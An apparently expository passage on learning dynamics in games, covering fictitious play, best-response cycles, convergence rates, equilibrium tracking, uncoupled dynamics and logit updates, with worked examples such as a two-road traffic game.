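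Fictitious play can fail even when the players are trying to coordinate, as Foster and Young show by example in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*. Shapley had suspected that it fails only in games that mix coordination with competition. Foster and Young also find that players do coordinate in the long run, with probability one, if they eventually forget old rounds and occasionally make random errors.

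### How common cycles are

We can draw payoffs at random to find out whether such games are unusual. In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) do this for two players who have n actions each and take turns switching fully to their best reply. Each action has exactly one best reply and there are only 2n actions, so play must eventually return to an action it has already visited and then cycle. The shortest possible cycle consists of two actions that are best replies to each other, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

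When the two players' payoffs are independent, there are about ½ log n cycles on average, which is 2.3 for 100 actions and 4.6 for 10,000. A cycle that uses ℓ actions of each player needs 2ℓ particular arrows, each with probability 1/n. When ℓ is well below √n, there are about n^{2ℓ}/ℓ possible cycles of this kind, so the expected number that occur is about 1/ℓ. Longer cycles are rare because the arrows usually lead back to an earlier action first. Summing 1/ℓ up to ℓ = √n therefore gives about ½ log n.

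| Payoffs | Expected pure equilibria | Expected cycles, including pure equilibria | Longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | about ½ log n | of order √n |
| Symmetric game | 2 − 1/n | about ¾ log n | of order √n |
| Zero-sum | close to 0 | about ½ log n | of order √n |
| Common interest | about n/2 | about n/2 | 2 (an equilibrium) |

Players can fail to find a pure equilibrium even when one exists. About 63% of large games with independent random payoffs have at least one, but best-response play reaches one with a probability of only about √(π/n), where n is the number of actions per player. That is 18% with 100 actions and 1.8% with 10,000. The probability is low because play typically takes on the order of √n moves before a player repeats an earlier action, and that player is equally likely to return to any action they have used. Play ends at an equilibrium only if the player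 repeats their most recent action.

A small amount of common interest changes this. In *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) give the two players the same payoff in each cell of the payoff table with probability p, and otherwise draw their payoffs independently. For any positive p, the probability that best-response play reaches a pure equilibrium approaches one as the number of actions, n, grows. Roughly, this is because a best reply gives the player who moves an unusually high payoff. With probability p the other player receives the same payoff, and then has at least an even chance of not wanting to move. Each move therefore reaches an equilibrium with a probability of about p/2 or more, whereas a cycle usually takes around √n moves to close. With p = 0.1, play takes about 20 moves to reach an equilibrium, so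 n must be well above 400 for this to happen reliably before a cycle closes.

These cycles also matter for players who adjust more gradually. Karelas and colleagues cite simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer in which a game's best-response cycles predicted whether several other learning rules, including fictitious play, would converge.

### The order of moves with many players

Three or more players can move in many different orders, and the order can decide the outcome. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, compare a fixed rotation with a random choice of who moves next. In large games, a fixed rotation almost never leads to a pure equilibrium, while a random order almost always does if one exists.

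When players move in a fixed rotation, the current actions and whose turn it is determine what happens next, so players who enter a cycle cannot leave it. When the order is random, they leave once a player whose best response lies outside the cycle happens to move. Play then converges as long as, from each action profile, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that most games satisfy the stronger condition that every non-equilibrium profile has a best-response path to every pure equilibrium. Among games with a pure equilibrium and no ties, the share that fails this condition shrinks exponentially as players are added, provided that each player has relatively few actions.

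The companion paper, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026), fixes the number of players and lets the number of actions grow. The share of games that fail then tends to 100% with two players, about 1.3% with three and 0.002% with four. The two-player limit fits the low chances calculated above.

Nobody has to organise a random order if each player best responds with some fixed probability in each round and otherwise keeps their current action. This also helps the two players in the previous section who kept copying each other's last choice, because there will eventually be a round in which only one of them switches. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule of this kind, in which players know only their own payoffs and the last round's actions, can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. However, the games in which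 this rule fails are rare in this count.

However, the count gives equal weight to every possible ranking of outcomes, and economic models are not random draws. The share of potential games in it shrinks almost to zero as the number of players grows, so we can learn little from it about road networks in particular. It also doesn't measure how long players need.

Karelas and colleagues report that Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza proved that in large two-player games with independent payoffs, players who switch to any better action reach a pure equilibrium with high probability if there is one, while players who always choose the best action do not. A player who accepts any improvement usually has many possible moves from each position, rather than a single best response, and some of those moves lead out of the cycle.

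### Fictitious play in zero-sum games

Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play always converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the speed of convergence remained unclear for much longer. Her proof works by induction on the number of actions. In 1958 Shapiro used it to bound the gap after t rounds by order t^{−1/(m+n−2)}, where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. This bound shrinks very slowly even in small games. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^{−1/2} for any number of actions.

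Rock-paper-scissors shows where this rate comes from. Suppose both players start with rock and, in a tie, prefer rock to paper and paper to scissors. They then play runs of the same move that last 1, 3, 5, 7, … rounds, so t = j² after j runs. Unlike in Shapley's game, the latest run makes up a shrinking share of all rounds, and the averages settle. The formulas for this game in Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) imply that the gap after every third run is exactly 4/(3√t).

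Daskalakis and Pan gave the first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, one player wins 1 from the other if both choose the same of n actions, and nothing otherwise. Ties between best responses are frequent, and if players resolve them in the least helpful way, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^{−1/n}. This left open whether the conjecture holds in general when players break ties by a fixed rule, though it does hold for this game.

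Wang settled the question with a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks only like t^{−1/3} and no ties occur after the first round. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Players stay in one copy for on the order of t^{2/3} rounds, then move to the next, and the links undo the progress made in the other copies. In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that the rate can be t^{−1/k} for any whole number k ≥ 2, in a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player and again no ties after the first round. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

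### How the slow games work

An action's score is its total payoff against all past play. In these games, both players face the same choice and always pick the same action, which earns zero against itself, so the top score never falls. The gap of the averages is twice the top score divided by t, so convergence is slow if the top score rises quickly.

In rock-paper-scissors, each cycle through the three actions raises the top score by the same amount but takes longer than the previous cycle. Early cycles are thus a cheap way to raise the score. Abernethy and colleagues add actions that send play back to them:

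1. In stage q, players go through cycles q to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes a number of rounds of order q² and raises the top score by about q.
2. An extra action then becomes the best response. Its payoffs copy those of the action that leads at the start of each cycle, with an added term that works as a countdown, so its score reaches the top only when the last cycle is complete.
3. Six reset actions follow. Three lower the scores of all the older actions, and three raise them again, until the differences between the rock, paper and scissors scores are what they should be at the start of cycle q + 1. The top score does not fall.
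4. Stage q + 1 begins with cycle q + 1, although play had already got as far as cycle 2q.

After Q stages, the top score is of order Q² and the number of rounds t is of order Q³, so the gap is of order 1/Q, or t^{−1/3}. The payoffs never change during play, so the difficult part of the proof is to find payoffs that produce the right resets at every stage. The enlarged game can then replace rock-paper-scissors in the same construction, which gives t^{−1/4}, and so on.

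With all constants set to one, these rates translate into the following numbers of rounds for a gap of 0.01.

| Result | Actions per player | Rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlin's conjecture | any | t^{−1/2} | 10⁴ |
| Wang | 10 | t^{−1/3} | 10⁶ |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 4 | 20 | t^{−1/4} | 10⁸ |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 8 | 76 | t^{−1/8} | 10¹⁶ |
| Daskalakis and Pan, unhelpful ties | 10 | t^{−1/10} | 10²⁰ |
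| Bound from Robinson's proof | 10 | t^{−1/18} | 10³⁶ |

Constants matter a great deal at the slower rates. Halving the constant would cut the number of rounds needed to reach a given gap by a factor of 4 at the rate t^{−1/2}, but by a factor of 256 at t^{−1/8}.

Experiments had long suggested that Karlin was right, and the exceptions are carefully built games that a modeller is unlikely to meet by accident. But researchers have proved the rate t^{−1/2} only for a few classes of games. These include games with a diagonal payoff matrix with positive entries, if each player breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the actions. They also include generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with the same action and use the same tie-breaking rule. Abernethy and colleagues list finding a general criterion as an open question.

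Continuous-time fictitious play is much faster, with a gap of order 1/t. This is the e^{−t} bound for the continuous best-response dynamic with time rescaled. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to about log t after t rounds, and e^{−log t} is 1/t. The slower rates therefore come from overshooting in discrete rounds. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, recover the rate 1/t by choosing in each round the step size that minimizes the gap. The constant depends on the game. They impose a small minimum step because play can otherwise get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with rock first move two-thirds of the way to paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good replies, and if the tie rule selects paper, the best step is zero. Since both players must use the same step, the method is better suited to computing an equilibrium than to describing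 behaviour.

### Slow convergence in potential games

In potential games, players who best-respond one at a time cannot cycle forever, but they are not guaranteed to reach equilibrium quickly. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the links of a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 result by Fabrikant and co-authors that finding a pure equilibrium of such games is PLS-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by successive improvements, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in polynomial time. If players could always reach equilibrium in a polynomial number of best responses, simulating them would be such an algorithm.

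The problem is easy if all players travel between the same two points of a network, like the 30 drivers on two roads. It is also easier with a continuum of drivers and delays that rise with traffic, because the potential is then concave.

Fictitious play can be slow even in two-player potential games. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) gives the following example, in which both players receive the payoff shown.

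| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 | Col 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Row 5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row 6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is the cell with payoff 11. From the bottom left corner, each best response leads to the next higher payoff, along a spiral toward the centre. Players who switch fully to the best response to current play reach the equilibrium after ten moves. In fictitious play, they visit the same cells, but each new action must first overtake the old action's accumulated payoff. If they keep their current action in a tie, they stay in the first six cells for 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds, and reach the equilibrium after about 4.7 million rounds. For larger tables of this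 kind, the time grows faster than exponentially in the number of actions. With a random starting point, the expected time is still more than 130,000 rounds, because one start in 36 is the bottom left corner.

The runs here grow even faster than in Shapley's game, yet play eventually settles, so growing runs are a sign of a permanent cycle but not proof of one.

This example is compatible with the exponential convergence that Swenson and colleagues proved in continuous time. Continuous time grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so 4.7 million rounds are only about 15 units of time. The delay comes mostly from the shrinking steps. With a constant step of 0.1, players who best respond to each other's current mixed strategies need about 145 rounds before both aim at the equilibrium.

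With more players, the delay can be far longer. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) constructs potential games with n players and two actions each in which the number of rounds fictitious play needs is doubly exponential in n, of order at least 2^{c·2ⁿ} for some constant c > 0. The path to equilibrium can pass through exponentially many action profiles, and the time needed grows exponentially with its length.

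The two-player result also covers rules that use a regulariser to smooth the response to accumulated payoffs, including exponential weights. With m actions per player, such rules can take a number of rounds exponential in m log m to get close to equilibrium, even if the learning rate shrinks over time.

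## Moving toward the current Nash equilibrium

Best-response play can cycle forever, and when it does settle, it can take millions of rounds. The equilibrium-tracking update avoids both problems because it moves players toward the equilibrium. It is the easiest of the three rules to run once we know the equilibrium, but it is questionable mainly because it assumes that the players know the equilibrium too.

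### The procedure

Write x*_k for a Nash equilibrium of the game as it stands in round k. The update is

x_{k+1} = (1 − γ) x_k + γ x*_k.

One round runs as follows.

1. Write down this round's payoff functions, including any toll or tax.
2. Compute the Nash equilibrium. If there are several, pick one by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Move play the fraction γ of the way there.

If the payoffs never change, the first two steps are needed only once. Subtracting x* from both sides then gives

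x_{k+1} − x* = (1 − γ)(x_k − x*),

so the distance to equilibrium shrinks by the factor 1 − γ in every round, whatever the game. With γ = 0.1, 35% of the initial distance remains after ten rounds, and less than 1% after 44. On the two roads, where the equilibrium share on road A is 2/3, drivers who all start on road B reach a share of 0.43 in ten rounds. Best-response updating reaches 0.65 in the same time, since its target of x = 1 is further away, but it then overshoots. Equilibrium tracking never does. With γ = 1, play is at equilibrium after one round.

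The same formula holds in Shapley's game, where fictitious play cycles forever, and in Cournot competition with 19 firms, because the derivation doesn't use the payoffs. If we replaced x* with any other state, play would converge to that state at the same rate. The modeller has put the equilibrium into the rule, so convergence is no evidence that real players would find it. Maheshwari and colleagues note that equilibrium tracking always converges when incentives are fixed, while best-response updating converges only in some games. But the comparison is uneven, because best-response updating must reach the equilibrium without being given it.

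Players who follow the rule may even move toward a worse action. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads with probability 0.8. The first player, who wins when the sides match, would gain by showing heads more often, but the rule lowers that player's probability of heads toward 1/2.

### When the equilibrium moves

The rule becomes more useful when payoffs change, because then we can ask how far play falls behind. Suppose that the equilibrium moves by at most δ per round, and let d_k be the distance between play and the current equilibrium. The update cuts this distance to (1 − γ)d_k, and then the equilibrium moves up to δ further away:

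d_{k+1} ≤ (1 − γ) d_k + δ.

Applying this repeatedly gives

d_k ≤ (1 − γ)^k d_0 + (1 − (1 − γ)^k) δ/γ.

The first term fades, so the distance settles at or below δ/γ. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, this bound is 0.05. The distance reaches the bound if the equilibrium drifts steadily in one direction. If the equilibrium moves back and forth by 0.01 instead, the distance is only about 0.006.

Adding a toll to the two-road game illustrates the lag. With a toll of τ on road A, the roads cost 2x + τ and 2 − x, and the equilibrium share on A is (2 − τ)/3 for tolls up to 2. A toll of 1/2 would produce the even split, which has the lowest average travel time. Suppose drivers start at equilibrium with no toll, and the toll then rises by 0.03 a day, lowering the equilibrium share by 0.01 a day. After 15 days the toll is 0.45 and the equilibrium share is 0.517, but with γ = 0.2 the actual share is still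 0.565.

Modellers usually know how much payoffs change and have to work out how far the equilibrium moves. Strong monotonicity, the condition with a margin m that appeared with Cournot competition, gives a bound. Let x be the equilibrium under payoffs F, and y the equilibrium under new payoffs G. Each is a best response to itself in its own game, so (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 and (x − y)·G(y) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and using the margin gives

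m |y − x| ≤ |G(y) − F(y)|.

If payoffs change by at most c per round, the equilibrium moves by at most c/m per round, and the lag is at most c/(mγ). In the two-road game, m is 3 when measured by the share on road A, so a toll increase of 0.03 moves the equilibrium by 0.01.

### Choosing among several equilibria

The lag bound is useful only if small changes in payoffs move the equilibrium a little. Kinks in this relationship are harmless. For example, once the toll on road A exceeds 2, nobody uses the road, and raising the toll further doesn't change the equilibrium. Maheshwari and colleagues rule out jumps by assuming that the equilibrium is unique and moves at most in proportion to the change in incentives.

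Road networks don't always satisfy this assumption. Suppose two roads take the same time regardless of traffic. Without a toll, every split of the drivers is an equilibrium, and the smallest toll on one road moves everyone to the other. Cui, Fazel and Du (2024), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prevent such jumps by making every road's tax rise with its traffic. If each of the two roads charges s times its share of drivers, and road A adds a toll τ, the equilibrium share on A is 1/2 − τ/(2s), which changes gradually with the toll. A larger slope s makes this share change more slowly but can also pull the equilibrium away from the one the designer wants, so Cui and colleagues choose the slope to balance the two effects.

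In larger networks, different patterns of routes can produce the same traffic on every link. Equilibrium traffic on each link is still unique if delays strictly increase with traffic. A modeller can then apply the update to link traffic without specifying the routes.

Coordination games are harder because they have several importantly different equilibria. Suppose people from a large population meet in random pairs. Each pair earns 1 each if both choose A, b each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. For any positive b there are three equilibria: everyone chooses A, everyone chooses B, or a share 1/(1 + b) of the population chooses B and the rest choose A. Here are three ways to select one.

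| Selected equilibrium | Target share on B when b = 1.01 | Target share on B when b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the highest payoff | 1 | 0 |
| The one nearest to current play, starting with everyone on B | 1 | 1 |
| The mixed one | 0.498 | 0.503 |

Under the first selection, a change of 0.02 in one payoff moves the target from one end of the range to the other. With γ = 0.1, the share on B then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A is the better choice only when the share on B is below 0.503, so in each of the first seven rounds people switch to the action that currently pays less. Best-response updating would have left everyone on B.

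The second selection avoids the jump, but the outcome then depends on where play started. Under the third, the target moves smoothly. Equilibrium tracking converges to it as easily as to the others, although best-response updating moves away from the mixed state after even the smallest disturbance. So we cannot use the rule to predict which equilibrium players will reach. The selection is an input, like the payoffs, and a modeller should state it and check whether the results hold under a different one.

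If the selection rule always picks the same equilibrium as the target, that equilibrium is the only fixed point. Play that starts at another equilibrium will leave it, even though no player can gain by deviating alone.

### What players would have to know

To compute the equilibrium, drivers must know how travel times depend on traffic, not just today's times. Players in atomic games need to know even more, because the equilibrium usually depends on the other players' payoffs.

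Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, use the continuous version of the rule, dx/dt = x* − x, to introduce this problem. It always converges, but each player's movement depends on everyone's payoffs. They call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's movement depends only on current strategies and on that player's own payoff function. Best-response updating is uncoupled and equilibrium tracking is not. They prove that no uncoupled dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. (The theorem covers smooth dynamics in continuous time, and convergence includes a standard requirement that small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially.)

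One of their examples has three players in a ring, each with two actions. Each player wants to differ from the next player. Player i earns a_i for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and nothing if they match. All the a_i are close to 1. In the only equilibrium, each player mixes so that the previous player is indifferent, which means choosing the first action with probability

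a_{i−1} / (1 + a_{i−1}),

where player 3 comes before player 1. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not at all on player 1's own.

To see why every uncoupled dynamic fails here, consider the game in which all the a_i equal 1, so that everyone's equilibrium probability is 1/2. Suppose player 1 is at a nearby probability y while the other two are at 1/2. This profile is the equilibrium of another game, which differs only in having a_3 = y/(1 − y). In that game player 1 must not move. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule player 1 doesn't move in the original game either. By the same argument, no player corrects their own deviation when the other two are at equilibrium. The matrix that governs small deviations therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts,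 as stability would require.

The proof uses only the information players have and makes no assumption about whether they are rational or try to raise their payoffs. It is consistent with the convergence results for potential and zero-sum games, because in those games a player's own payoffs reveal something about the other players' payoffs, and in a zero-sum game they determine them completely.

Later work found ways around the theorem, one of which is to combine memory with random experimentation. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that two rounds of memory are enough to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. For example, players can repeat their action if nobody changed actions in the last two rounds and their own action is a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Because the search is random, it can take very long.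 Even more sophisticated uncoupled rules are slow in the worst case. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that in games with n players and two actions each, the number of rounds needed to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially in n.

Another way is to give players an internal state, such as a forecast of where payoffs are heading. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it from nearby. However, they also construct pairs of games for which no single rule can learn the mixed equilibria of both. Players who don't know the others' payoffs would have no way to tell which rule they need.

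### An impossibility theorem for fully informed players

Knowing everyone's payoffs doesn't remove every obstacle. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) ask whether any continuous, deterministic rule without memory, whatever information it uses, can make the Nash equilibria, and nothing else, the long-run behaviour of a game. They define long-run behaviour broadly, to include every chain recurrent state, meaning any state to which play can return if we allow arbitrarily small nudges along the way.

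They prove that no rule achieves this for one two-player game with three actions each. Ties between actions are so common in this game that its equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all strategy profiles is solid, with no holes. If every starting point flowed into the loop in the required way, the rule would continuously deform the solid set into the loop, which is impossible without tearing it. Therefore, under every rule, either some equilibrium is not chain recurrent or some chain recurrent state is not an equilibrium.

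Equilibrium tracking that moves play straight toward one fixed equilibrium y on the loop converges from everywhere, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem, which requires more than convergence. Under this rule, the other equilibria on the loop are no longer resting points, and y is the only recurrent state. Slowing play down near every equilibrium, so that it stops at each of them, would fix this but create another problem. A small nudge could then push play off another equilibrium z, from which it would travel across the inside of the loop to y, and further small nudges could carry it back along the loop to z. The states it crosses inside the loop would therefore be recurrent, although they are not equilibria.

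Play can return in this way only along an unbroken chain of equilibria. In a nondegenerate game, which has no such coincidental ties, the equilibria are isolated points, so nudges cannot move play from one to another. Milionis and colleagues prove that the slowed-down rule meets their full requirement in these games. Almost all games are nondegenerate, so their theorem is not a strong practical objection to equilibrium tracking.

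They also prove a version for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. It applies to a set of games with positive volume, so it doesn't depend on exact ties. But it requires the recurrent states to be exactly the approximate equilibria, and a rule that moves toward a single equilibrium isn't designed to meet that requirement.

### The difficulty of computing one step

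A more serious objection is that even a single step is probably hard to compute. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, study the rule that moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium, and prove that if its steps could be computed efficiently in every game, then P = PPAD. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated efficiently into finding a Nash equilibrium. If the two were equal, there would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria in all games. Nobody has found one, even for two players, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

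With a known step size, the reason is simple algebra. Rearranging the update gives

x* = x_k + (x_{k+1} − x_k)/γ,

so anyone who can compute one step can also compute the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that the direction of the step is enough. It tells us that an equilibrium lies somewhere on a particular line. The line passes through only a few regions of the strategy space that differ in which actions are in use, and in each of them a system of linear equations shows whether the line contains an equilibrium.

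They conjecture more generally that if any rule with easily computed steps converged to equilibrium in every game, P would equal PPAD. This conjecture, which is still open, is much harder to prove, because such a rule might take exponentially many steps, in which case no single step would give the equilibrium.

These results concern the worst case over all games, and many games that modellers use are easy to solve. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that linear programming finds the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. Maximising a concave potential does the same for congestion games with a continuum of drivers. But the continuous best-response dynamic also converges in both classes, and it requires much less of the players. Among large games, then, equilibrium tracking mainly adds a guarantee of convergence where the equilibrium may be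 too hard to compute. Small games such as Shapley's are an exception, since we can solve them by hand even though best-response play cycles.

### When the rule is a reasonable model

The best case for equilibrium tracking is that it can summarise the result of fast learning between slow changes, even if it doesn't describe how anyone thinks. Suppose a city changes its tolls once a month and drivers adjust daily. On the two roads without a toll, best-response updating with a daily step of 0.1 brings the share on road A to within 0.07 of equilibrium in nine days or fewer, from any starting point. A model with monthly time steps can then treat traffic as being at equilibrium and leave out the daily adjustments.

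A modeller can use the same reasoning to choose γ. If daily learning closes 5% of the remaining distance to equilibrium, over 30 days it closes 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, so a monthly model should use γ = 0.79. This works only if the daily rule converges in the game being modelled, which the modeller has to establish separately.

The rule can also describe players who follow a planner or a public forecast. A navigation service with good data could compute the equilibrium and advise drivers how to reach it. If everyone follows the advice, both roads cost 4/3 and no driver gains by ignoring it. If only a few follow it, some of them would gain by ignoring it. Suppose all drivers start on road B and a tenth of them take the advice, which sends two-thirds of this group to road A. Road A then costs 0.13 and road B costs 1.93, so the drivers told to stay on B would have done far better by taking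 A. Partial steps toward equilibrium therefore require either trust in the planner or some inertia.

Maheshwari and colleagues cite two papers as sources for the equilibrium update, and both study the planner's problem. Cui and colleagues consider a planner who doesn't know the delay functions, sets taxes on roads, and then observes the resulting equilibrium traffic and delays. The ideal tax on a road is its traffic multiplied by the slope of its delay, which is the total delay an extra driver adds for the others. On the two roads at an even split, this tax is 1 on road A and 1/2 on road B, and the difference is the toll of 1/2 found above. To estimate the ideal taxes, the planner has to try some that push traffic to levels not yet observed. The number of trials needed to come within ε of the lowest social cost is at most of order βF²/ε, where F is the number of roads and β limits how quickly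 the slope of a delay can change. The analysis doesn't model how drivers learn. It assumes they are at the new equilibrium in every round, which amounts to γ = 1.

Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, also have travellers reach equilibrium in each period, after which the planner raises tolls on roads above capacity and lowers them on roads below it. Over T periods, the total excess cost and the total violation of capacity grow only like √T in expectation, so their per-period averages go to zero. The equilibrium assumption is mild here because travel times don't depend on traffic, so each traveller can choose the route with the lowest personal cost, including tolls, without knowing anything about the others. Assuming fixed travel times is more demanding, but Jalota and colleagues defend it on the grounds that real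 travel times stay roughly constant until a road reaches capacity.

In a setting like that of Cui and colleagues, a planner who measures too early would underestimate the effect of a toll. Suppose that a toll of 1/2 on road A lowers the equilibrium share from 0.667 to 0.5, but drivers close only a fifth of the remaining gap each day. After one day the share is 0.633, and a planner who takes this for the new equilibrium will put the effect at a fifth of its true size. After ten days, the share has moved 89% of the way to the new equilibrium.

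## Regularised updates and where each of them stops

A best response can switch completely when payoffs change by a tiny amount, and equilibrium tracking requires players to know an equilibrium, which they rarely do. Regularised updates use only payoffs and respond to them gradually. Three common ones are the logit update, exponential weights and projected gradient. One formula generates all three, so they are easy to confuse, but they stop at different states.

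### The regularised choice

A regulariser h is a continuous, strictly convex function on the set X of allowed strategies. For a list of payoffs v = (v_1, …, v_n), the regularised choice is

Q(v) = argmax over x in X of { v·x − h(x) }.

Subtracting a strictly convex regulariser h(x) from v·x leaves exactly one maximiser, which changes continuously with v. The function Q that maps v to this maximiser is called a choice map. A weight ε on h sets the strength of the regularisation. Maximising v·x − εh(x) is the same as maximising (v/ε)·x − h(x), so the choice becomes Q(v/ε). This choice is close to a best response when ε is small and close to the strategy that minimises h when ε is large.

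The highest value the player can reach is the convex conjugate of h,

h*(v) = max over x in X of { v·x − h(x) }.

Hadikhanloo and colleagues use the fact that Q is the gradient of h*. If v_i rises by a small amount δ, a player who keeps the old choice x = Q(v) gains δx_i. By the envelope theorem, adjusting the choice adds almost nothing to this gain, so ∂h*/∂v_i = x_i, the i-th component of Q(v).

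The function h* is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in v. Its gradient Q therefore satisfies (Q(w) − Q(v))·(w − v) ≥ 0 for any two payoff lists v and w. So if one action's payoff rises and the others stay the same, that action's share cannot fall.

### Softmax and projection

The most common regulariser is the negative of Shannon entropy, h(x) = Σ x_i log x_i, which is lowest when all actions have equal probability. At the maximum of v·x − εh(x), shifting a little probability between two actions must leave the objective unchanged. The derivative v_i − ε(log x_i + 1) is therefore the same number for every action. Solving for x_i, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the softmax formula:

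x_i = exp(v_i/ε) / Σ_j exp(v_j/ε).

Every action, however bad, gets a positive probability because the slope of x log x falls to minus infinity as x approaches zero.

Substituting the softmax back into the objective gives the conjugate of εh, which is ε log Σ_j exp(v_j/ε). The gradient of this function is the softmax. As *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) notes, adding a constant to every payoff raises the function by the same constant and leaves the softmax unchanged. The softmax therefore depends only on payoff differences, so a program can subtract the largest payoff from all of them before taking exponentials, which prevents numerical overflow.

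The other standard choice is h(x) = ½ Σ x_i². In this case

v·x − h(x) = ½|v|² − ½|x − v|²,

so the best x is the allowed strategy closest to v, and Q is a projection. To project onto the set of probabilities, subtract the same number from every v_i and replace negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the results sum to one. With two actions, A's probability is ½ + (v_A − v_B)/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

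Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, call a regulariser steep if its slope is unbounded as an action's probability approaches zero. A steep regulariser, such as entropy, always gives every action a positive probability, whereas a quadratic one can give some actions zero probability. For example, suppose there are two actions, A's payoff is 1 higher than B's, and the regularisation weight ε is 1. The softmax, which comes from entropy, then gives A a probability of 0.73, while the projection, which comes from the quadratic regulariser, gives it a probability of 1.

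### The logit update

The logit update moves play toward the softmax of current payoffs:

x_{k+1} = (1 − γ) x_k + γ L(x_k), where L_i(x) = exp(F_i(x)/ε) / Σ_j exp(F_j(x)/ε).

In an atomic game, each player applies the softmax to their own expected payoffs against the others' current strategies. Players need to know the current expected payoff of every action, and past payoffs have no influence. The weight ε is also called the noise level, because the same formula describes players who see each payoff with an independent random error (from a Gumbel distribution with scale ε) and pick the action with the highest observed payoff.

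The update stops where x = L(x). Such a state is a logit equilibrium. Taking logarithms for any two actions gives

ε log(x_i/x_j) = F_i(x) − F_j(x).

At a logit equilibrium, actions with higher payoffs have more users, but their payoffs remain unequal. At a Nash equilibrium in which every action is in use, all payoffs are equal, so the right-hand side is zero. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) point out in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* that this state can be a logit equilibrium only if all actions have the same share. The Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, but that of the two-road game does not. A Nash equilibrium with an unused action is never a logit equilibrium, because the softmax gives every action some weight.

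On the two roads, with x for the share of drivers on road A, the condition is ε log(x/(1 − x)) = 2 − 3x. The solution is x = 0.599 for ε = 0.5 and x = 0.647 for ε = 0.1, so noise keeps the drivers closer to an even split than at Nash equilibrium, where x = 0.667. With ε = 0.5, the cost is 1.20 on road A and 1.40 on road B, and this difference persists.

How far a logit equilibrium can be from Nash equilibrium depends on ε. Because x maximises F(x)·y − εh(y) over all y,

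F(x)·(y − x) ≤ ε(h(y) − h(x)) ≤ ε log n.

The last step holds because h lies between −log n and 0. The gap is therefore at most ε log n, a bound that Abdelraouf and colleagues also derive. In the two-road game with ε = 0.5, the bound is 0.35 and the actual gap is 0.08. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 and the gap is 0.02.

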